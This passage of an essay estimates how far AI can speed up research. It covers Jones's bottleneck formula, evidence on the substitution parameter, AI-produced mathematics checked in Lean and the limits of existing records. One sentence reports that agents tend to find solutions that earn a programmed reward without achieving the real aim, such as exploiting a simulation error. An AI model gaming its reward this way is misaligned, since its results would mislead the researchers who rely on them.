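### How high the ceilings are

Official statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending, so Jones mostly assumes that machines take the other third. In his main examples θ is −1. If machines then become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

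1 / (1 − s × (1 − 1/√λ))²

where s is the machines' share of spending. Cheaper machines have the same effect as better ones, because only output per dollar matters.

With s at one third, a tenfold improvement makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, a hundredfold improvement about twice as fast, and unlimited productivity 2.25 times as fast. In the unlimited case, the machines' third of the budget is freed for the remaining tasks, so 1.5 times as much of each can be done. The machine tasks also no longer lower the harmonic mean, which speeds progress by another factor of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

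Even that estimate is too high for AI, because the third of research spending that goes to machine tasks includes telescopes, buildings and electricity. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, unlimited productivity at that half speeds up progress only 1.44-fold.

Moving money between inputs also changes the earlier figure for a drug study in which thinking is a fifth of the cost. If the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, a 13-fold fall in the price of thinking gives the 1.2-fold gain reported earlier. With θ at −1, researchers can use a little less of the other inputs by thinking more, and the gain rises to nearly 1.4-fold.

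Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now. The table applies Jones's formula to a field where machines initially do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending. The entries are multiples of today's rate of progress.

| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Machines no more productive than now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
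|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no ceiling |

If machines take over half of the human tasks and become ten times as productive, progress speeds up about fourfold. The speedup is smaller if machines take over no new tasks, even if they become infinitely productive. If people keep a fraction q of their present tasks, the maximum speedup is 1/(q × (1 − s))², so halving the tasks left to people quadruples it. This favours building AI that does most of a field's work adequately over AI that does a small part of it superbly.

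Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as his standard for "transformative" AI, because the industrial revolution raised growth rates 10- to 20-fold. With these numbers, AI has to take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible. If it takes over 60%, machines need to be about 100 times as productive as now, and if it takes over 80%, about 10 times. So if more than half the human tasks in a field need people to do physical work in a laboratory, even Amodei's country of geniuses would not speed up research in that field tenfold.

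The right-hand column of the table assumes that every machine, including telescopes and centrifuges, improves without limit. If only AI improves without limit, and it covers half of the tasks machines do now, then by the same calculation the ceiling of 225 falls to about 18 and the ceiling of 4 falls to 2.25. Even if AI took over every human task, progress could rise only 36-fold until somebody built better instruments. By then, a field that depends on heavy equipment would have little else worth spending money on.

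*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, also separates these two kinds of improvement. When technology advances by 1%, a given amount of computing does η% more research work, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. A 13-fold yearly fall in the price of reaching a given test score is the kind of gain that η describes. A planner can infer little from it about μ, on which the ceilings depend.

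All of Jones's multiples describe the initial jump. If each discovery makes the next one harder, the acceleration fades as the easier ideas run out, and he cites evidence that this happens in the economy as a whole and in computer chips. An acceleration can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computation with two necessary steps, where the total resources needed are the sum of what each step uses. Once AI has made one step use almost nothing, improving that step further barely reduces the total. The paper calls the result a "growth spurt".

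### The evidence for strong bottlenecks

These ceilings depend heavily on θ. If machines account for a third of spending and nothing new is automated, unlimited productivity multiplies progress by 2.25 when θ is −1, by about 3.4 when it is −0.5, and by about 11 when it is −0.2. There is no ceiling when θ is 0.

The main direct estimate comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which looked at how differences among team members affect the success of their papers and patents in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, which means that a team's success depends more on its weaker members than an ordinary average would suggest.

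Jones also looks at past cases where research tools improved enormously. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up to match. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, won its makers a Nobel Prize, but the rest of drug design still takes a long series of experiments.

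In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) made the same argument about the whole economy, that bottlenecks limit the gains from even an enormous improvement in one input. Over about fifty years, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of around 10^17, while total factor productivity, a measure of how much output an economy gets from its inputs, has grown about threefold.

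The economy-wide comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose θ were zero, so that there was no ceiling, and computing had a constant weight of 3% in the economy. A 10^17-fold improvement in computing would then multiply output by 10^17 to the power 0.03, or about 3.2. Either strong bottlenecks or computers' small share of the work could therefore explain roughly what happened. Jones would presumably answer that 3% looks low because computers are now in nearly every office and home.

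Jones concedes a different problem with the regression example, which is that nobody has a good measure of progress in economics. Still, regression is a large part of what economists do, and it is hard to believe that the subject advances thousands of times faster than it did in 1950. Together with the estimates from teams, this makes a fairly good case that θ is below zero in most fields, but a much weaker case that it is −1.

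### Bottlenecks across the economy

Even a field that escapes its own bottlenecks may not change people's lives much. Jones compares a combine harvester, which brings in millions of pounds of corn a day, with a restaurant, where cooks and waiters work much as they did fifty years ago. Farm goods became cheap and now take up a small part of spending. Slow improvement in restaurants, schools and construction, which take up a larger part, holds down average productivity growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967.

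So Jones expects slow tasks to hold back each field of research, and slow fields to hold back the economy. If productivity rose a hundredfold in half of the economy and stayed the same in the other half, the harmonic mean would put the overall gain at just under twofold. Health is similar, because a person whose heart disease is curable can still die of cancer or dementia. In the old three-factor ranking, faster progress in some fields raises the importance of advances in slower neighbouring fields and lowers that of further advances in the fast ones.

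A small acceleration would still be valuable. A 1.44-fold speed-up would raise productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, and Jones calculates that after 150 years at that rate, living standards would be about 50 times as high as today's. At 1.8%, they would be about 15 times as high.

### Whether human teams are a guide to AI

Ahmadpoor and Jones measured how people combine with other people, so their result may not apply to adding AI thinking to a project that lacks samples. Papers with a weak co-author could also do worse for other reasons. For example, the best researchers may pair up with each other on the most promising projects and leave mixed teams with the rest. Mixed teams would then produce weaker papers even if the weaker co-author were not a bottleneck.

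Jones acknowledges that the study varied people, not machines, but argues that the same analytic principles apply and that each field needs its own estimate anyway. That seems reasonable as a research plan, but it means the −1 in his examples is a placeholder for most of the fields he applies it to.

Direct estimates for AI are hard to get. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to make one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using AI research itself. In their baseline model, thinking could readily replace computing power, so the bottleneck was weak. When they changed the model to allow for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, thinking could hardly replace computing power at all, and the bottleneck became nearly as strong as possible. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

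### Thinking as a way round a bottleneck

Jones's formula takes the list of tasks as given, whereas Amodei expects intelligence to change it. He says other inputs will severely limit intelligence at first, but over time it will find ways around them. For example, it might develop a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the science enough to make some human trials smaller or unnecessary.

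Historical data give this idea some support. Estimates of θ tend to be higher over long periods than over a year or so, and a value of zero describes long-run economic growth fairly well. The economist Charles Jones suggested a reason in 2003. If a factory suddenly has twice as many workers and the same machines, the workers get in each other's way, but within some years the owners find methods that suit the new mix.

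Amodei writes about biology, where he did research before working on AI. He argues that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or controlling living things, such as CRISPR gene editing or cheap genome sequencing. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Successful projects often start small, and many discoveries could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

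Some of this evidence fits other explanations. A long delay might mean that researchers lacked an idea or some other tool. Amodei also says that promising directions, such as mRNA vaccines, waited years because other scientists wouldn't support them. More intelligence wouldn't obviously have helped there, since the inventors already had the idea and needed other people to believe in it and fund it.

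The overall speedup also depends on how the major discoveries combine with the rest of biology. Suppose they account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while everything else stays the same. If the two halves add, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If each needs the other, as in a harmonic mean, it becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei believes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, which would put the true speedup closer to his figure. One reason to doubt this is that a drug can spend a decade in trials even when its target is good.

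Amodei and Jones are closer than their tone suggests. Amodei describes AI as a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It designs experiments, controls laboratory robots and tells people which experiments to run, so his tenfold figure already assumes very broad automation. He and Jones differ on what counts as automated. An experiment that an AI designs and a person carries out still contains a human task in Jones's accounting, and it still takes as long as the biological processes in the cells take.

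New methods also create new work. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed some of the central tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. Jones said AI could help to overcome bottlenecks, but that when researchers get very good at one thing, something else becomes the bottleneck. He expects AI to have the biggest effects on jobs that are already done entirely on a computer.

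### Extreme inputs

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, thinks formulas of this kind are unreliable for very large changes. His post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* is about AI research, with computing power as the fixed input, but most of his objections apply to any field.

Under the formula, if two inputs matter equally and one stays fixed, unlimited growth in the other can raise output only 2-fold when θ is −1, 4-fold when it is −0.5 and 32-fold when it is −0.2. These ceilings differ from Jones's because no money moves between the inputs. Davidson reports that estimates of θ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. He finds any ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and is doubtful about any below 30. He argues that unlimited brilliant researchers could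 design better experiments, stop bad ones early, run smaller ones and improve every piece of software involved, whereas the estimates often come from settings like washing-machine factories, which have no real equivalent to these improvements.

The data behind the estimates also cover too narrow a range to show how high the ceiling on output is. Studies typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, while forecasts about AI extrapolate over many factors of ten. When one of two equally important inputs doubles, output rises by 37% if θ is −0.5 and by 41% if it is −0.1, a difference that could easily be obscured in ordinary economic data. But the ceilings for those two values are 4 and 1,024 times the original output.

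Defenders of the formula can reply that research has already had some extreme inputs, such as telescopes and the 10^17-fold fall in the cost of calculation, and that no explosion followed. These cases are good but limited evidence, because a telescope does only one thing, and nobody has yet seen what happens to a laboratory when general reasoning becomes a million times more plentiful.

Davidson also objects that the economic estimates count workers but don't account for how smart or fast they are. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. This objection applies less to Jones's model, whose productivity term covers speed and quality as well as numbers, and to the team study, which compared stronger and weaker researchers. But the researchers in that study were all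 within the human range of ability, as were the employees considered in the survey.

Another objection is that the formula assumes every task is necessary. Davidson thinks AI research has several routes to the same result, and that researchers will take whichever route needs least of the scarce input. If so, progress depends on the best route, and researchers can avoid a bottleneck on one route by using another. Much of mathematics works this way, since any valid proof will do, but drug approval doesn't, because a regulator who wants results from patients won't accept a substitute. Whether a field's tasks are all required or are alternatives to each other may matter more than the exact value of θ.

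One reader of the post raised a different objection, imagining a world with today's computers and only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks a tenth as fast as a typical one. Using the same formula and the same θ, Bob could conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up his work only about fourfold. This is absurd, since existing AI companies already work far more than four times as fast as Bob would.

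The example refutes any version of the argument that assumes the two inputs start out in balance. Jones's version still holds, as long as spending reflects scarcity. In Bob's world, thinking would be by far the scarcer input. If it took 99% of spending, the ceiling with θ at −1 would be 10,000-fold. Estimating a field's ceiling therefore requires measuring the current balance between its inputs.

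Davidson guesses that θ for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that shortages of computing power matter little at first and a good deal later. He says he wrote the post quickly and could change his mind, and that a sceptic could reasonably respond by accepting a low maximum speed. For other fields, his arguments give more reason to think the ceilings are uncertain than to think they are high.

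### Measurements that would help

Theta doesn't affect the gain from a small improvement in AI. Jones shows that a 1% rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of spending, so a laboratory can roughly estimate the value of slightly better AI from the share of its budget that goes to AI. Theta determines how quickly this rule becomes inaccurate as the improvement gets larger.

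Spending data could also help estimate θ. If bottlenecks are strong, a laboratory whose AI becomes much cheaper will spend a smaller share of its budget on AI for the same tasks. A hundredfold drop in price cuts AI's share from 33% to about 5% if θ is −1, but leaves it unchanged if θ is zero. The comparison has to follow a fixed set of tasks, because AI also takes over new ones, which raises its share. Rising AI budgets alone are therefore consistent with bottlenecks being strong or weak.

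Measuring the share of tasks that AI can perform requires a different sort of test. Jones suggests building on PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that examiners can grade individually. It tests both people and AI, so it can show where AI does more per dollar. Most benchmarks report a model's average accuracy across questions. That suits an exam, but a model that is right 98% of the time will complete 50 necessary steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. If the steps need checking, the count of tasks has to include the checking.

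Cunningham and colleagues argue that the exact formula depends on differences between people and AI that nobody understands well, but that for many purposes researchers need only its slope, which is how much research speeds up when AI gets a little better. For AI research, they estimate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has recently made research about 9% more productive. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself only if this gain is at least 15%. The 9% is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and there is ample evidence that it has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. No public data exist on how much the companies spend running models for their own research.

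An experiment could test the bottleneck more directly. Jones proposes deliberately varying the inputs to individual tasks, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials in AI research. A funder could run a similar trial in biology, giving some laboratories a large allowance of AI, some more technicians and equipment, some both and some neither. If AI alone did little and the combination did far more than the two separate gains added together, the funder would have good evidence of a bottleneck. If AI alone did nearly as well as the combination, the funder could put off spending on technicians and equipment. The trial would need to run for several years, because Amodei's argument is about what researchers do once they have had time to change their methods.

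## Problems that can be solved and checked inside a computer

Some research can be done entirely on a computer, so no slow physical task holds it back. DeBardeleben puts pure mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science in this group. A problem belongs to it if someone has stated the question precisely, the information needed to answer it already exists, and a machine can check a proposed answer with little computation. AI models solved hundreds of such problems in 2026, including several of the most famous in mathematics.

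### Why a problem must meet all three conditions

The degree–diameter problem meets all of them. The problem is to find the network with the most points, where each point has at most a set number of lines to other points (the degree) and any point can be reached from any other within a set number of steps (the diameter). Researchers keep a public table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of degree and diameter. A claimed record is a list of connections, so a program can check it by counting. DeBardeleben found 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, which changed 80 of the 126 entries. The increase in replacements coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but the table's history is incomplete and he doesn't claim that AI caused the increase.

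"Find a good electrolyte for a battery" is a vague goal. A programmer can make it precise by asking for the highest stability score in a simulation, but that is a different goal, because simulations are often crude. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that agents are particularly good at finding solutions that earn the programmed reward without achieving the real aim. The top electrolyte might score well only because of a mistake in the simulation, and ten thousand agents would find that mistake sooner than one would.

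Whether a drug prolongs life is a precise question, and a computer could analyse the results of a good trial in seconds. But if nobody has run the trial, the information doesn't exist. Hospital records may show that patients who took the drug lived longer, though doctors may have given it to healthier patients. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using such records to narrow down the possibilities, but not as a substitute for experiments, because records alone establish only correlations.

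A question can also be precise and need no new information, yet have answers that are hard to check. In February 2026, this was true of First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that such answers are hard to verify without expert review, because each is a long argument in a specialised field. If the model had made a thousand attempts, experts would have had to read them all.

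That obstacle has since become much smaller, because AI models have learned to translate ordinary proofs into Lean. In August OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in tokens, and that the same model then wrote a Lean proof of each. A problem that failed the third condition in February might therefore have met it by the autumn.

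### Scanning a whole field

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the internal model that had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. They contain solutions or progress on 372 (about 9%) of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had given the model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

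OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The rate of complete solutions was therefore about 6%. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the main results had Lean proofs in the first days, about 42% of the number of manuscripts. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* put the share at about 45% in November.

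OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two relied on. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for new mathematics. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a sign error. Mass production makes such errors more likely to spread, because the manuscripts build on one another. For example, the release includes a 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, and it depends on two other new results from the same collection.

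Research funders usually choose a problem before paying for work on it, while OpenAI tried every problem on a long list and kept whatever worked. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, trying the whole list cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. Even $4 million is less than the $6.5 million that the Navier–Stokes tokens would have cost at public prices.

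At 80,000 Hours' rate of $100,000 for a year of skilled work, or about $50 an hour, one attempt costs as much as 2 to 20 hours of a mathematician's time. A committee meeting to discuss whether a problem is worth trying could easily cost more than the attempt. Careful selection made sense when an attempt took several years of someone's career. For problems that meet the three conditions, it now often makes more sense to try first and discuss only the ones that fail.

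Trying every problem also avoids relying on people's guesses about difficulty. The results include progress on 90 of the 500 open mathematics problems that AI models ranked as most important. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model made progress on 18% of them and 8% of the rest. This comparison is rough because famous problems may have received extra effort. Still, a planner who left out the 500 as too hard would have missed some of the best results.

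We can infer very little from the 9% figure about the other 3,600 or so problems. Some may be false as stated, some may be nearly solved, and others may be far beyond any current model. Whether to try one again also depends on how much effort has already been spent on it. If a problem is still unsolved after three hours of work, doubling the effort takes only three more hours, and Cotton-Barratt's rule would often favour trying again. If 10,000 agents have already worked on it for a week, doubling the effort takes all of them another week. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, all successes, so outsiders can't learn much about where it got stuck. A list of failures with the effort spent on each would help other researchers almost as much as some of the proofs.

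The share of problems solved also depends on which problems are on the list. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The 9% result is not a reason to expect that a model will solve 9% of the open problems in another field, or that running the same model again will solve another 9% of these.

A scan also goes out of date quickly. In June, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported on First Proof's second set of problems, which OpenAI's best public model and three university systems had attempted. By 21 September, OpenAI's newer internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The problems and models were different, but someone who had ruled out a problem in June would have had good reason to retry it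 in September.

### Counterexamples, codes and calculations

A counterexample is often the easiest answer to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told Scientific American that people's belief in the conjecture had probably held them back. She thinks the experts who gathered to study the model's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Thomas Bloom, quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, said AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches that people dismiss as not worth their time.

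By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had similarly shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone can verify the example extremely quickly, but brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

A mistaken belief also delayed an answer in cryptography. A widely used US standard for elliptic-curve encryption, adopted in 2000, relies on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. People trying to trace the seeds had followed an employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an internal model traced them in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator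 started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. The programmer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. Nobody could have known beforehand that the surviving information was enough, since a seed from a truly random source would have left no trail, but the attempt was worth making because it took only half an hour.

Many calculations in theoretical physics need no new experiment. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 right, for under $3 each on average, while a day of skilled work at $100,000 a year costs about $400. Comparing answers with human solutions is an easy check, but several of the model's answers seemed wrong at first because the human solutions contained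 errors.

AI can also check old human work. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, which play a role like that of the primes in whole numbers. Its proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, wrote a computer-checked version in 24 days. They found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

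### The Riemann hypothesis and machine-checked proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. If the hypothesis is true, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, and the number of primes below x differs from the predicted value by at most roughly the square root of x.

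On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier setting and steered the search towards another where he saw a chance to combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. A person therefore had a larger part in this proof than in most of OpenAI's October results.

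The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Using several programs guards against a bug in any one of them.

People can decide whether to believe the theorem without reading all 17 million lines. As Quanta Magazine explains, they only need to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended. How much work that takes depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. A related theorem in OpenAI's October release has a 199-page proof, but its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A statement that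 needs many new definitions takes longer to check and has more places for mistakes. Machine checking therefore works best on old, famous problems, whose terms already have agreed definitions.

The proof is hard for people to understand. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

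### What an answer is worth

A mathematician who spent ten years proving a theorem showed that it was true, and usually also found an explanation and a new method and became a better mathematician. These benefits came together, so nobody had to decide how much each was worth. A Lean proof that an agent writes in an afternoon may show only that the theorem is true.

The value of an answer, apart from its proof, depends partly on what people expected. By Peirce's reasoning, an answer is useful when it removes uncertainty. OpenAI's October release includes a proof that randomness gives no extra power to computers with very little memory. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that nobody had seriously doubted this. Learning that it is true changes little, so most of the proof's value must come from its method. The same release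 answers a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. Most specialists had expected the opposite answer, so this one changed their beliefs before anyone had studied the proof.

An answer is also worth more if other work depends on it. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and proving it makes them all unconditional at once. The practical benefits are much smaller. The October theorem on the zeta function ruled out zeros in part of the region where they might have been. According to Leech and colleagues, this lets certain tests for prime numbers run without random choices, but the random versions were already fast. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a very common calculation in engineering, by so little that he doesn't expect anyone to use it.

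An answer alone can also lose its value quickly. The mathematician Frank Calegari described the October theorem as a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. It was the best result of its kind for six and a half weeks, until Alpöge's theorem implied all of its conclusions about the zeta function. The technique used to prove the October theorem, a new "sieve" for separating primes from other numbers, may still be useful, but only to people or models that learn how it works.

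The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect mathematics from AI, condemned the October release and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the group also called the publication of over 700 papers at once a display of power rather than scholarship. The group urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Tao reposted the statement.

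Aaronson finds the objection untenable. He argues that mathematical problems belong to anyone who wants to try them, and that the objectors haven't explained how leaving them unsolved would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He also thinks nobody could enforce such a ban once the abilities reach ordinary subscribers. But he agrees with the group that understanding is valuable. He has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they could use them to do new things, some of them practical. The one exception he allows is that people might be happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well.

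If models can apply an idea that no person understands, human understanding is valuable mainly for its own sake and for keeping people in charge of the subject. Otherwise, an unread proof is of little use until someone understands it. The October collection gives some evidence that models can build on each other's work, since four other papers in it cite the theorem on the zeta function. But those papers are all mathematics and come from the same model, so they are weak evidence about whether AI can carry ideas into engineering or medicine without people who understand them.

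Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The October release contained a proof with a Lean certificate. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, full of irrelevant citations and built on a strange new code (a scheme for representing information) that nobody in the field had used. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra for two of the basic claims, which it assembled from pieces scattered throughout the paper. AI can therefore also reduce the work of understanding a proof, although AI had made this one hard to understand in the first place.

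Even so, the bare answer helped Moshkovitz. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code, and she can now look for it knowing that the conjecture is true. Counterexamples also save effort, because they show that a proof is impossible, as it was for anyone trying to prove Erdős's conjecture over 80 years.

Training is harder to replace. DeBardeleben points out that junior scientists develop judgement by doing work that senior ones delegate to them, including the routine work that agents now take over. The mathematician Ken Ono told Scientific American that language models already outperform most of the best graduate students in some ways, and he expects teaching creativity to become essential. Students can still learn by solving problems that AI has already solved, as they do with textbook exercises. But a doctorate requires an original result, and a university that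 keeps judging students by their theorems will be judging them by something AI can produce for a few hundred dollars. A funder who wants trained mathematicians may have to pay for training directly instead of getting it as a by-product of research grants.

OpenAI has said it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand major results produced by AI. A good explanation of a proof becomes more valuable as unread proofs accumulate, because understanding is an economic complement to proofs. A mathematician deciding what to do next year might therefore achieve more by explaining one of the October results than by trying to prove something new before the next model does.

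### What remains hard

The October collection is difficult to explain as luck, though luck was a reasonable explanation for the earlier unit distance result. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that in the unit distance problem the model had found one of the cases where experts had tried and missed something. Only 78 of the October collection's 372 results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs. At least one, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, uses an invention completely unfamiliar to specialists.

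More than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems survived the scan, but a smaller collection from Epoch AI is more informative about what is left. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a set of open problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, chosen because a program can verify a solution. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a model gets four attempts at each problem, with up to a million output tokens per attempt. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, so a problem that models fail to solve in Epoch AI's test may just need more computing.

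Tests marked by a program can't include questions that nobody has stated precisely. Mathematicians also decide which objects deserve a definition, which of two theories is more natural, and what a new subject should be about. A program can't check these decisions, so a scan of open problems can't settle them or measure how well AI makes them. People may keep an advantage longest here, but this is uncertain, because the lack of a test doesn't show that AI is bad at such decisions.

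Finding good problems has become harder relative to solving them. The 4,000 problems had built up over many decades, but at three hours each, enough agents working in parallel could attempt them all in an afternoon. Moshkovitz thinks mathematics could become heavenly for people with vision and creative ideas that AI can check and carry out. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

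AI can also help pose problems. It is already good at turning an informal question into a precise Lean statement, and it can produce new conjectures in any quantity. It is less reliable at judging which conjectures matter. DeBardeleben describes a test in which models ranked published scientific hypotheses, and even the best method was far from dependable. He also cites a system that generated ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped getting further from its starting point, although it kept finding connections among existing concepts. Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to grade its open problems by significance.

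## Problems that wait for data and experiments

Most scientific questions require information that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can answer them with a computer alone. Somebody first has to take a measurement, run an experiment or wait for something to happen. How much cheap AI thinking helps depends on why the information is missing and what it would take to get it.

### What existing records can't settle

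Two explanations can fit the same records. Suppose a hospital's files show that 10% of the patients who took a drug died, against 20% of those who didn't. Perhaps the patients were all alike and the drug halves the risk of death. Or perhaps the drug does nothing, robust patients die 5% of the time and frail ones 25%, and doctors gave the drug mostly to the robust. If three quarters of the treated patients were robust and three quarters of the untreated were frail, the death rates again come to 10% and 20%. Unless somebody recorded who was frail, neither one statistician nor 10,000 agents could tell from the files which explanation is right.

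A randomised trial can show whether the drug works. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, both groups have about the same share of frail patients. The death rates will be about 10% with the drug and 20% without it if the drug works, and about 15% in both groups if it doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues add that past records can't reliably predict what will happen under new conditions without extra assumptions.

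Information theory has a general rule of this kind, the data-processing inequality. If X is a fact about the world, Y is everything on record and Z is anything that people or machines work out from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Z) is the amount of information that Z carries about X. Thinking can bring out information that is already in the records, as it did with the seeds of the elliptic-curve standard, but it can't add any.

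Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, gives an example from antibody research. A laboratory makes a variant of an antibody and sees no sign that it sticks to its target. The variant may bind weakly, the cells may have made too little of it, or it may have folded badly. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart only after measuring the same properties in many other variants.

Published records also leave out many failures. Ding cites a study that followed completed social science experiments and found that many researchers never submitted their null results to a journal. Companies keep much of their data private, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI working only from public data may propose experiments a company has already tried and rejected.

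### Four physical limits

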